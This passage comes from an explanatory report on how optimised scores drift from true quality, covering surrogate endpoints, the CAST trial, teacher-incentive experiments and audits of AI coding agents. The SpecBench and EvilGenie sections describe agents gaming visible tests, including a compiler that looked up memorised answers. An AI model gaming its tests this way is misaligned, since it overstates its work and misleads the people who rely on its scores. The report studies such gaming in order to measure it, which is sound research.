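The one-factor formula assumes straight-line relationships, but proximal causal inference is a family of methods that use proxies without assuming any particular shape. Its standard form handles a hidden confounder, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. Suppose managers gave the optimised agent to the easier projects, and nobody recorded how difficult each project was. *Proximal Balancing for Causal Effect Estimation under Unmeasured Confounding* (Jung, 2026) summarises the approach. The analyst needs one proxy for the confounder, here difficulty, that may affect the treatment but not the outcome, and another that may affect the outcome but not the treatment. The proxies must also satisfy completeness, which means roughly that they vary enough with the confounder to reveal its influence. The analyst then solves an equation for a function of the proxies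 that stands in for the confounder, but small errors in the data can produce large errors in the solution.

Gaming cannot affect proxies recorded before optimisation began, so this method could correct for how managers chose projects. But it still needs outcome data, which the coding project lacks.

Guo, Ghassami and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Causal Inference for Hidden Outcomes*, extend the approach to an outcome that nobody observes, using three proxies for it. They first require the usual conditions for estimating a treatment effect, which random assignment of the agent would largely meet. Apart from a technical condition on the distributions, the remaining ones concern the proxies:

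| Condition | Requirement | How optimisation could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Among projects with the same true quality, treatment and recorded background, the three proxies are independent | Some projects are gamed more than others, and gaming raises several proxies together |
| Completeness | Two of the proxies vary enough with quality to distinguish any two distributions of it, and the third at least differs between any two quality levels | The agent earns full marks whatever the quality |
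| Known range | The analyst knows which quality levels occur in each group | The agent produces a kind of bad program that did not exist before |
| Labelling | Some known feature of a proxy, such as its average, equals true quality or at least puts the quality levels in order | Gaming adds an unknown amount to the average |

These conditions are in one respect weaker than Fu and Green's, because they allow the treatment to change how the proxies behave. Suppose programs are either good or bad, and three reviews normally average 70 for good programs and 40 for bad ones. If gaming adds 10 points to every review of every optimised program, the averages become 80 and 50. The method can still separate the two groups by how the reviews vary together, label the higher-scoring group good, and estimate the share of good programs correctly.

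On a continuous scale, the same 10 points would look like a real 10-point improvement unless the analyst knew of a proxy whose average gaming had not changed. Gassiat and colleagues' method of separating signal from noise similarly left a constant undetermined. Gaming is also unlikely to add the same amount on every task, because an agent games some tasks much more than others. Independence is therefore probably the first condition to fail, and completeness becomes less likely to hold as the scores approach their maximum.

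In one of Guo and colleagues' simulations, the true effect was about 0.45. Treating a single proxy as the outcome gave about 0.67, while their method gave 0.44 with 1,000 observations. In a harder case with three quality levels and only 200 observations, the method's estimates had a standard deviation of more than 2 around a true effect of about 0.54. The simulations support the method where its conditions hold, but they are not evidence about proxies that somebody has optimised.

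Liu and Ghassami (2026), in *Treatment Policy Design in the Presence of Measurement Error*, consider a single error-prone measurement of a hidden confounder. They prove that the treatment's effect is not identified if the mechanism that turns the confounder into the measurement is unknown, and show that knowing this mechanism would restore identification under further conditions. When a score is optimised, past knowledge of the mechanism goes out of date, because gaming changes how quality turns into a score.

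### What disagreement can refute

Several metrics can show that a claim about quality is false even when they cannot identify quality itself. Suppose a firm says that two metrics both track average quality in the same units, and optimisation raises one by 6 and lowers the other by 2. At least one of them has failed to track quality, but the numbers do not show which. If both had risen by 6, the results would have been consistent with the firm's claim, but equally consistent with gaming that raised both metrics.

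With only three metrics, the one-factor model can fit almost any set of covariances, since it has three unknowns to match three numbers. A fourth metric brings the count to six covariances and four unknowns, so the model can fail. It implies, for example, that

cov(1,2) · cov(3,4) = cov(1,3) · cov(2,4).

If gaming affects only metrics 1 and 2 in the earlier example, the left side is 9 × 4 = 36 and the right side is 4 × 4 = 16, and this mismatch refutes the model. If gaming affects all four metrics, both sides are 81 and the model passes the test.

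VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation*, show how to use a treatment as a further test. When one hidden factor explains the covariances among several indicators, researchers often assume that treatments affect the indicators only through that factor. They point out that a good fit does not justify this assumption. If it is true, the treatment's effects on the indicators must be proportional to their loadings. With loadings of 1, 2 and 0.5, an optimiser that raises the first metric by 6 must raise the others by 12 and 3. If they rise by 4 and 0 instead, the optimiser did not affect the metrics only through the common factor.

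They applied the same logic to how answers on a life-satisfaction scale relate to later deaths, and found strong evidence against a single underlying "life satisfaction" with this role. They also warn that a rejection does not show which causal structure is correct. For the coding project, a rejection would cast doubt on the claim that optimisation simply improved quality. It would not show that quality fell, and the test would not detect gaming that raised every metric in proportion to its loading.

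Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, considers the possibility that an algorithm predicts something other than its intended target. Suppose a university wants to predict which applicants will thrive but cannot measure thriving directly. It has acceptable proxies, such as later grades and employment, and does not want the algorithm to predict race or gender. Coston's test checks whether the algorithm predicts every acceptable proxy better than it predicts the unwanted attribute. In an admissions example, the test established this for gender but not for race. A failure to establish it is inconclusive, because the test may lack the power to detect a real difference.

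The coding project's owners could likewise check whether their judges' ratings predict bug reports and repair times better than they predict program length. If so, that would be evidence against the judges merely rewarding length, but it would not rule out other forms of gaming that nobody had thought to list.

### Surrogates and the surrogate index

Past data on the target help in a different way. Medical researchers often cannot wait years to count deaths, so they use a surrogate endpoint, a quicker measurement, such as tumour shrinkage, that stands in for the outcome of interest. A strong correlation with the outcome does not make a surrogate valid. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) traces the first practical criterion to Prentice in 1989. This criterion requires the outcome to be independent of the treatment once we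 know the surrogate. In the coding example, to meet it, optimised projects that score 90 must be worth as much to the owners as other projects that score 90.

Technology companies use an extension of this idea called the surrogate index, which Athey and colleagues introduced. An analyst takes historical data that contain both short-term measurements S and the long-term outcome Y, and fits a function h(S) that predicts Y. In a new experiment, the analyst computes h(S) for everybody and reports the difference between the treated and control averages. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, state the two assumptions that make this valid:

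- Surrogacy: given the short-term measurements, the long-term outcome has the same distribution with the treatment as without it.
- Comparability: the relationship between short-term and long-term outcomes is the same in the historical data as in the new experiment.

To see what gaming does to the index, return to the project whose score rose from 60 to 90. Suppose that in all past projects, which nobody optimised, maintainability was 50, so the target was always the score plus 50. The index then predicts a target of 140 for a score of 90:

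| | Score | Predicted target | Actual target | Predicted harm | Actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 60 | 110 | 110 | – | – |
| Optimised, mild neglect | 90 | 140 | 130 | −30 | −20 |
| Optimised, severe neglect | 90 | 140 | 100 | −30 | 10 |

Comparability holds here because an unoptimised project today behaves just like the old ones. Surrogacy fails because optimisation affects the target through maintainability as well as through the score. It also fails because points can be faked, and a project that reaches 90 with memorised answers is worth less than one that reaches 90 honestly. Knowing whether a project was optimised therefore still helps us predict the target after we know the score.

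Adding short-term measurements to the index can make surrogacy more plausible. Including maintainability would close the path in this example, but the owners would then have to measure it.

Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024), in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, divide surrogacy into two requirements. The treatment must affect the outcome only through the surrogate, and no hidden factor may influence both the surrogate and the outcome. Gaming violates the first requirement, but the second can fail even without gaming. For example, people with more free time both watch more of a streaming service and keep their subscriptions longer, so a naive index overstates how much extra viewing will improve retention.

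One remedy is to learn from past experiments instead of ordinary historical data. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) uses the random assignment in many past experiments to separate the surrogate's effect on the outcome from that of hidden factors. The method can also allow for some effects that bypass the surrogate, if other short-term measurements are rich enough proxies for them.

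Past data on the target can stand in for measuring it under a new treatment only if the learned relationship between score and target also holds under that treatment. Suppose every past experiment raised the score by making programs better, and the target rose by one point for each extra point of score. Those data would not show how the target responds to an incentive that raises the score by drawing effort away from maintainability. Data from experiments with similar incentives could, if they included measurements of the target.

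Hartog and colleagues found signs that both assumptions fail in data from 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. Their alternative predicts an experiment's long-term effect directly, rather than through individual outcomes, by using past experiments whose short-term effects followed a similar course. This relaxes the original assumptions but still matches experiments on measured effects, so a gamed rise in the score could be matched with a genuine one if the two looked similar enough.

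### The surrogate paradox

Using a surrogate can lead to an error in the direction of an effect as well as its size. Suppose an incentive adds 2 points to the score, and each extra point by itself adds 1 to the target. The incentive also displaces effort from unmeasured work, which removes 3 from the target. The net effect is

2 × 1 − 3 = −1,

a harm of 1. An analyst who knew the effect on the score and the value of each point, but not the cost of the displaced effort, would report a benefit of 2.

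Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment improves the surrogate and improving the surrogate improves the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. Yin and colleagues repeat an example, with invented probabilities, in which this happens even though a drug for irregular heartbeats affects survival only by suppressing them. Suppression raises the chance of survival by 98 percentage points for 30% of patients and by 1 point for the other 70%. The drug makes suppression 19 points less likely in the first group and 97 points more likely in the second. On average, the drug increases suppression by 62 points and suppression increases survival by 30 points, but the drug lowers survival by about 5 points because it makes suppression less likely in the patients who benefit most from it.

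Yin and colleagues also derive a condition that rules out the paradox when the surrogate and the outcome are both binary. The surrogate's average effect on the outcome must exceed a threshold that an analyst can calculate from earlier data on the outcome in the control group and new data on the surrogate. In the heart example, the effect is 0.30 and the threshold is about 0.37, so the condition correctly fails to rule out the paradox. The basic version of the condition assumes that no effect bypasses the surrogate, so it does not protect against displaced effort.

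### The CAST trial

A real trial of such drugs also found that they increased deaths. Heart-attack survivors with frequent irregular beats were more likely than others to die suddenly, and several drugs suppressed those beats, so doctors prescribed them in the expectation of saving lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this expectation. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, reported the results for 1,498 patients whom the investigators had randomly assigned to one of two drugs or a placebo. All of them had already responded to a drug with fewer irregular beats. After an average of ten months, the deaths were:

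| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 | 26 |
| Share who died | 8.3% | 3.5% |

The drugs more than doubled the death rate in patients whose surrogate measure had improved, probably because they could themselves provoke fatal disturbances of the heart's rhythm, which the count of irregular beats did not capture. Nobody had gamed that count, so a surrogate can fail badly without manipulation. The investigators discovered the harm because they randomised patients and counted deaths. Yin and colleagues also cite a claim that flecainide (sold as Tambocor) killed more than 50,000 people, but that estimate concerns use outside the trial and is much less certain than the trial's count.

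### How firms use surrogates in 2026

Online platforms run experiments on a scale that few medical researchers could match, and they rely heavily on surrogates. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Experiments typically last three days to three months, but the firms care about results over quarters or years. A standard task is to use a week of clicks, comments and return visits to predict how a change to a ranking algorithm will affect the number of daily users in six months.

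The experts generally preferred simple surrogates. They found it hard to improve on an "autosurrogate", which uses the short-term effect on a metric to predict the long-term effect on the same metric. They considered reversals between short-term and long-term effects rare. In a review of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time.

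This record is encouraging for ordinary product changes, but it provides little evidence about gaming. The long-term results in the Netflix review came only two months after the start, and an autosurrogate and its target are the same metric at different times. Good agreement between them does not show that either tracks something the firm never measures, such as whether users are better off. Teams usually stop experiments with very bad early results, so the sample also has less long-term data on harmful changes. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is still little systematic public evidence on reversals.

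The exceptions they list resemble proxy failure. Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking system for a random group of users, and the biggest effects came from removing terms that had held back clickbait and pages built to carry adverts. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube did the opposite and ranked "trashy" videos lower. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it exceeded that of a comparison group. Reversals also occur in games that push players hard to spend money, which raises revenue at first but later drives players away.

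One participant said "metric gaming" can ruin a surrogate that used to work. A firm might find in past experiments that engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60, and then start sending users a notification every seven days. Day-7 engagement would rise, but for a reason absent from the experiments that established the link. The participants generally agreed that a surrogate index works well only for experiments of the same kind as those used to build it, and that a firm must run at least some long experiments to validate one.

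## What does measuring the target directly reveal, and what does it miss?

The owners of the coding project could measure maintainability directly without running an experiment for years. They could give the finished program to a programmer who has never seen it, ask for a new feature and time the work. The time taken would be an audit measure, meaning one that nobody optimised and that measures the target or a hidden dimension.

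Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, ran an audit of this kind with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. Some participants added a feature to a web application, with or without an AI assistant. Others were then each given one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI. Code written with AI took about as long to extend as code written without it, and its quality afterwards was not significantly different. The experiment took place in late 2024, before autonomous coding agents were common, and AI use in the first phase was not randomised. The experiment also compared AI assistance with no assistance, so it does not show what happens when an agent pursues a test score.

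### What an audit measure needs

An audit measure has to depend on the hidden dimension. If the owners run the agent's program on a thousand extra inputs, they learn more about whether it works, but nothing about whether anyone can maintain it. In the two-feature model, a second measurement that depends only on x₁ does not narrow the range of possible harm. The time a stranger needs to extend the code depends on x₂, although one small extension may not reveal problems that would emerge after twenty.

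The owners must also avoid optimising the agent for this measure. If they train it to shorten that stranger's working time, the time becomes another score, and the agent may learn to make the most likely extension easy and neglect the others.

Finally, the owners should choose at random which projects to audit. Suppose half of a firm's optimised projects suffered the mild neglect of the first example and have a target value of 130, while the other half suffered the severe neglect and have a value of 100. The average is 115. Without optimisation it would have been 110, so optimisation raised the average by 5. If the owners audit only projects that attract complaints, they will mostly find values of 100 and conclude that optimisation did harm. A random sample of 100 projects would estimate the average with a standard error of 1.5 points.

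### The gap, the level and the harm

Auditing a random sample of optimised projects estimates the level of the target, v¹. If the score and the target share a scale, s¹ − v¹ is how far the score overstates the target. Harm is v⁰ − v¹, and auditing optimised projects cannot estimate v⁰.

Take two invented agents, and let the score be the percentage of their code changes that pass the tests and the target be the percentage that a maintainer would accept:

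| | Pass the tests | Acceptable to a maintainer | Gap | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, not optimised | 50 | 45 | 5 | – |
| Agent A, optimised | 90 | 60 | 30 | −15 |
| Agent B, not optimised | 50 | 45 | 5 | – |
| Agent B, optimised | 65 | 40 | 25 | 5 |

Agent A ends with the larger gap, yet optimisation helped its owners and harmed Agent B's. The definitions imply that

harm = (increase in the gap) − (increase in the score),

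which is 25 − 40 for Agent A and 20 − 15 for Agent B. A widening gap therefore means harm only if it widens by more than the score rises.

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) records a real case of a gap that widened while the target improved. SWE-bench is a benchmark made from past bug reports and feature requests in open-source Python projects. An AI system writes a fix, and hidden tests from the project's own solution determine whether it works. Ahmed and colleagues used language models to write a fix and a visible test for each of 449 such issues.

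Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 229 fixes that passed the visible tests, but 50 of them (21.8%) failed the hidden tests or broke something else. Ahmed and colleagues then let the model revise the other 220 fixes using the visible tests. Another 22 passed, but 14 of those failed the hidden tests, raising the failure rate among passing fixes to 25.5%. Yet the revisions resolved seven new issues and broke two that the first attempt had resolved, a net gain of five. Anyone who saw only the failure rate would have thought that revision made things worse. However, nine changes are too few to rule out chance, and the hidden tests do not cover maintainability.

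### Code that passes the tests but that nobody would merge

Reviewers can look for problems that no test covers. *Research Update*, an August 2025 report from the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares test results with manual review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time. METR reviewed 15 of the agent's changes by hand and judged none ready to merge into the projects' code.

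Four of those 15 changes had passed all the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems and two had other quality problems, such as code that was hard to read. METR roughly estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the average time the original tasks had taken.

This gap arose mostly because the agent left undone work that the tests did not check. The agent did not game the tests, which it never saw, and METR excluded runs in which it had found the human solution online. However, the sample is tiny, and the reviewers did not maintain the projects.

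In a larger follow-up in March 2026, four active maintainers of three SWE-bench projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written changes and decided whether they would merge them. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, and the maintainers did not know who or what had written each one. The main analysis covered changes that had passed the benchmark's automated grader and assumed that maintainers would reject any that had failed. That assumption looks reasonable, because in a small check on 27 issues, the grader had rejected an acceptable change in only one.

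Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, and their standards change. To allow for this, the researchers also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged in the past. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. The researchers therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so that 34% became 50%. On average, the grader's pass rate was 34.9 percentage points above the maintainers' acceptance rate before this adjustment and 24.2 points above it afterwards. Those two gaps imply the average rates:

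| | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the automated grader | 58% | 58% |
| Accepted by maintainers | 23% | 33% |
| Gap | 34.9 points | 24.2 points |

The adjusted gap depends heavily on those 47 changes. A 95% interval for the true acceptance rate of human-written changes runs from about 55% to 81%, and across that interval the gap ranges from about 16 to 30 points. The adjustment also assumes that strict or inconsistent reviewing affects human and AI changes equally. The gap is probably real on any of these figures, but the standard error of 2.7 points understates the uncertainty about its size.

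The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style and others because they broke existing code or did not solve the problem. Better tests could have caught many in the second group, so the gap comes partly from weak testing and partly from neglect of qualities that are hard to test. The comparison also put the agents at a disadvantage because they had one attempt, while human developers usually revise a change after a reviewer's comments.

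This study measures a gap and a level, but it cannot measure harm because it has no changes from the same agents without optimisation for passing tests. The human-written changes are not a substitute because they have different authors, so comparing them with the AI-written ones shows only whose work the maintainers preferred.

The trend over time is also inconclusive. The grader's scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the maintainers', with a standard error of 5.5. For models that were the best at their release, the difference was only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. Even if the gap were reliably widening, maintainers could still be accepting more of the agents' work every year.

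### SpecBench: hidden tests as the target

Reviewing code by hand is slow, so some researchers audit it with a second set of tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) includes 30 programming tasks, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. An agent receives a written specification and visible tests that each check one feature. It never sees the held-out tests, which combine the features as real use would. For a database, separate visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, while a single held-out query might require all three.

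Zhao and colleagues define the "reward hacking gap" as the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate. They ran the agents inside search programs that select which version of the code to develop further. Visible scores were close to 100% in most settings, while held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code's gap was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points under all three search programs. For agents using OpenAI's Codex, the gap depended more on the search program and was largest under the one that always kept the version with the best visible score.

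Gaps were also larger for weaker models and for larger tasks. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

When nearly every visible score is close to 100%, the gap is roughly 100 minus the held-out score. The two trends then mean that weaker models fail more held-out tests and that all models fail more of them on bigger tasks. We would expect both even if no agent gamed anything.

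Zhao and colleagues interpret the gap as gaming. They argue that the held-out tests require nothing beyond the specification and that a reference program passes both the visible and held-out tests, so a genuine implementation should too. This supports the conclusion that visible scores overstate how well a program meets its specification. For some purposes, that is all that matters. NIST, the US standards agency, argued in 2025 that an evaluation's validity depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood or meant.

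But an agent can also fail held-out tests because it cannot do the work. *Countdown-Code* (2026), another study of gaming by coding models, states that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones "is not, by itself, evidence of reward hacking". It checks the code for signs of gaming, such as values copied from the visible tests.

The case studies in *SpecBench* show how many different things can produce a gap:

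| Program | Visible tests | Held-out tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler that looks up memorised answers | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Genuine C compiler from earlier in the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| Database with a separate routine for each feature | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| Claude's C Compiler, developed elsewhere | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

The first program is a clear case of gaming, because the agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The database is harder to classify. Its routines work individually but cannot pass information to each other, and Zhao and colleagues say the agent was not deliberately hacking. Failures of this kind were much more common than deliberate exploits.

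In an additional experiment, Zhao and colleagues partly separated misdirected effort from inability by adding tests of combined features to the visible set and leaving the held-out set unchanged. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, as we would expect if the agent had been capable of the work but had no incentive to do it. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points. On several other tasks it hardly moved, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign that combining the features was simply difficult. The database result should be read with some caution because that task has only 11 held-out tests, each worth about 9 points.

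Claude's C Compiler shows that a gap can arise without any optimisation of the visible score. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote this compiler under human supervision, using a suite of tests from the GCC compiler project instead of the visible tests. Almost all its held-out failures came from accepting invalid programs, which the GCC suite did not test for. Zhao and colleagues describe this too as reward hacking. It is at least a clear case of a hidden dimension, but we can't tell whether the compiler would have handled invalid programs better if it had not been developed against the GCC tests. Also, 150 of the 299 held-out tests in this task came from the GCC suite, so about half of the audit measure had already been a target for this compiler.

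An agent can also have a small gap without doing good work. Some agents produced compilers that did not work at all and had a gap of zero because they failed both sets of tests. *EvilGenie* (2025) found three cases in which an agent used a shortcut that passed both the visible and the held-out tests without solving the problem in general. When an audit finds an undeserved pass, the checker may be at fault. In one example from *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), an agent wrote all seven required tests but put them in the wrong file, and the checker passed it anyway.

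*SpecBench* treats the score on held-out tests as the target, so it can detect only the failures that those tests cover. A program could pass them all and still be impossible to maintain. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a finite set of tests cannot certify that a program meets its whole specification.

The benchmark comes closest to measuring harm with the first two compilers in the table. The search program had a genuine compiler that passed 43% of the held-out tests, then replaced it with the lookup table because the table's visible score was higher. Optimising beyond the earlier version therefore lowered the held-out score by 43 points. But this is a single striking case, and the earlier version was also a product of optimisation. Compared with the unfinished starter code, the lookup table probably did no harm. Plotting the held-out score at each step of the search in the same runs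 could provide more general evidence. Zhao and colleagues instead plot the gap, which tends to persist or grow with more search.

An earlier study by the same researchers, included as an appendix, does have a natural baseline. Agents tried to speed up 43 short routines for graphics processors. The visible score was the speed of the routine on its own, and the hidden measure was the speed of training a whole AI model with the routine installed. Slower training than with the original routine would be harm, because nothing else had changed. But the study counts a run as reward hacking whenever the routine got faster on its own and the training did not. Its figure of 73.8% therefore combines runs that made training slower with runs that made no difference or failed to work.

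### Randomise the optimisation, then audit both groups

To estimate harm, the owners of the coding project could randomly divide new projects into two groups. In one group, the agent sees the test results and revises its work until the tests pass. In the other, the same agent works from the same specification without seeing any results. Maintainers who do not know which group a project belongs to then audit a random sample from each. The estimate of harm is

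(average audited value without optimisation) − (average audited value with it).

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before the work starts, so the unoptimised group shows what the target would have been in the optimised group. If audited values vary between projects with a standard deviation of σ, and the owners audit n₀ projects in one group and n₁ in the other, the standard error of the estimate is

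√(σ²/n₀ + σ²/n₁).

With σ = 20 and 100 audits in each group, the standard error of the difference between the group means is 2.8 points. A study of this size would probably detect a harm of 10 points and miss a harm of 3.

If the auditors mark every program 10 points too low, the error cancels out in the subtraction. But the estimate will be biased if their error differs between the groups, for example because optimised code looks tidier than it is. The owners must also count projects that the agent abandoned, since leaving them out could make the groups differ again. The design identifies average harm, which can conceal large differences between projects. An average benefit of 5 could mean that every project gained 5, or that half of them gained 20 and the others lost 10.

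Economists have used this design in schools. In *Teacher Incentives*, Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) studied a Dutch charity's programme in western Kenya that rewarded teachers if their school did well in the government's district exams. The prizes, which included suits, crockery and bed linen, were worth between 21% and 43% of a typical month's salary. The organisers picked 50 schools at random from a list of 100 and ran the programme in them for two years. The prize formula gave pupils who missed an exam a very low mark, so that schools could not gain by keeping weak pupils away.

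The charity also set its own exams in all 100 schools, and these had no bearing on the prizes. They served as the audit measure. In the second year, when teachers understood the programme better, its effects were as follows, in standard deviations of pupils' scores:

| Measure | Counted towards prizes | Effect of the programme | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize formula | Yes | +0.215 | 0.075 |
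| Government exams | Yes | +0.136 | 0.071 |
| Charity's exams | No | −0.017 | 0.064 |

About two-thirds of the gain on the formula came from persuading more of the enrolled pupils to sit the exams. Head teachers reported more exam-preparation sessions, but teachers were no more likely to turn up for work or set homework. Pupils also improved more on difficult multiple-choice questions than on questions where they had to write in an answer, which suggests they had learned not to leave blanks.

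Despite these signs of gaming, the estimated harm on the charity's exams was only 0.017 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from a benefit of 0.11 to a harm of 0.14. Glewwe and colleagues conclude that the programme did little for broader learning, but they see no sign that it damaged it. However, the interval includes a loss as large as the one among Atlanta's pupils in reading. The difference between the government's exams and the charity's was not statistically significant either, so the evidence of gaming also depends on the other signs.

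The format of the audit may have affected the results. In the first year, the charity's exams were multiple-choice, like the government's, and the estimated effects on the two were almost identical (0.046 and 0.048, neither significant). In the second year, the charity used mostly write-in questions, and its exams showed no gain. An audit that resembles the score too closely may reward the same tricks as the score. But the second-year exams covered only English and maths, so they could not detect harm in other subjects or outside the classroom.

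The trial also had no comparison group free of exam pressure, so it identifies only the effect of adding prizes to existing pressure. Teachers in the other 50 schools still faced a national leaving exam whose results made front-page news, and schools in both groups were offering preparation sessions before the programme began.

Results from one school system may not carry over to another. Glewwe and colleagues describe a randomised trial in India in which paying teachers for test gains also raised scores in unrewarded subjects and on unfamiliar questions designed to test understanding. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, this could happen if work on the rewarded task makes the other tasks easier, although better exam technique might also explain the higher scores.

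*Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity* (Andrabi and Brown, 2022) reports a trial in 230 Pakistani schools. Compared with no incentives, rewarding teachers for test scores and rewarding them for a manager's evaluation raised test scores by similar amounts. But pupils did worse on other outcomes when the reward depended on scores than when it depended on the manager's evaluation. This comparison doesn't establish whether score-based pay was better or worse for those outcomes than no incentive.

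### When the audit becomes a target

Neal (2013), in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*, points out that the features that make a test measure consistently also make it easy to coach for. Once teachers' rewards depend on the test, coaching distorts what the scores reveal about both pupils and teachers. Neal therefore recommends one assessment system for measuring learning and another for rewarding teachers, much as the Kenyan trial used separate sets of exams to measure learning and to award prizes.

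SWE-bench shows what can happen without this separation. Its hidden tests originally gave an independent check on whether AI-written fixes worked, but developers then competed for the highest score. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) tested agents on more recent issues. The best agent resolved 22.96% of issues from projects in the original benchmark and 18.89% from other projects, even though the latter were generally simpler. The difference is modest, but is what we would expect if developers had tuned their agents to the familiar projects.

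OpenAI later stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the benchmark, and encouraged developers to use a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro. Within eight months, the leading models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) then reported an audit of SWE-Bench Pro. An automated review with human supervision classed 27.4% of the tasks as broken, and experienced engineers classed 34.1% as broken. Some tests rejected correct programs over details missing from the instructions, while others accepted incomplete work. After the audit, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro.

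A model that solved every sound task and no others would score 72.6% by the first count or 65.9% by the second, so at least about 8 to 14 points of the top score of 80.3% must have come from tasks that the reviewers considered broken. The solutions to those tasks may still have been good, but the benchmark cannot show whether they were.

An audit can become a target even if no agent ever trains on it. Suppose the owners audit 20 agents of equal quality, with a standard error of 3 points for each, and hire the one with the best result. By luck alone, that agent's audited value will be about 5.6 points above the average. Auditing it again on new projects would remove this error, but not errors that the auditors repeat. If they tend to overrate code with confident comments, this selection favours an agent that writes them, and the same auditors will probably overrate it again.

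## Can the target be learned from human judgements?

An audit can show that an agent's code fell from 10 to 1 in maintainability, but it cannot show θ, the number of test-result points that one point of maintainability is worth to the owners. Few owners could state a figure for θ, but most could say which of two programs they would rather have, and an analyst could infer θ from their choices.

Suppose the owners compare the original program, with 10 points on each feature, to an optimised one with a score of 16 and a maintainability of 1. The optimised program is worth 6 − 9θ more to them. If they choose each program equally often, this difference is zero and θ is two thirds.

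### From choices to values

Reward learning is the general form of this inference. A reward function assigns a number to each step of an agent's behaviour to represent what somebody wants. The total over a complete run, called the return, corresponds to the target v. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm infers the reward a person is pursuing from how they do a task. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train chatbots, people choose one output from each pair they are shown. The developers typically fit a reward function to these choices and train the model to score well on it.

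Both methods need a model of how people choose. The usual one for comparisons is the Boltzmann model, in which a person prefers run a to run b with probability

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(G(a) − G(b)))).

Here G is the return and β measures how reliably the person picks the better run. With β = 1, people choose a run that is better by 1 point 73% of the time and one that is better by 3 points 95% of the time. An analyst who knows β can invert the formula and infer a 1-point difference from a frequency of 73%. If the evaluators see everything and make unlimited comparisons, their choices therefore determine the return up to an added constant. The constant cancels when we subtract one return from another, so in this ideal case the choices would reveal the harm in moving from any outcome to any other.

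### What each kind of judgement leaves open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what many kinds of data leave unknown about a reward function, even in unlimited amounts. For each kind, they describe the transformations of the reward function that would leave the data unchanged. The data identify the reward function only up to these transformations.

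One such class is potential shaping. Suppose we give an agent a bonus Φ(s) for entering a state s and take it back when the agent leaves. With a discount factor γ for later rewards, the reward for moving from s to s′ changes by

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a complete run these added rewards cancel, apart from a constant that depends on the starting state, so the best behaviour stays the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that expert demonstrations likewise identify the reward only up to such a potential, however rich the data are. A second class of changes redistributes reward among the possible results of one action without changing the action's expected reward.

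| Unlimited data on | Changes to the reward that the data cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| Choices between complete runs, with Boltzmann errors | Potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting states; changes to steps that no run can reach |
| Error-free choices between gambles over complete runs | The same, and multiplying every reward by a positive number |
| The policy of a demonstrator who makes Boltzmann errors | Potential shaping; redistribution among an action's results |
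| The policy of a demonstrator who always acts optimally | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |

Errors make comparisons more informative, because their frequency shows how strong a preference is. If an owner never errs, their choice of the original program over the optimised one shows only that θ is above two thirds.

### When the ambiguity matters

Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same decision. Most of the data sources they study are good enough to find the best behaviour in the environment where people supplied the data.

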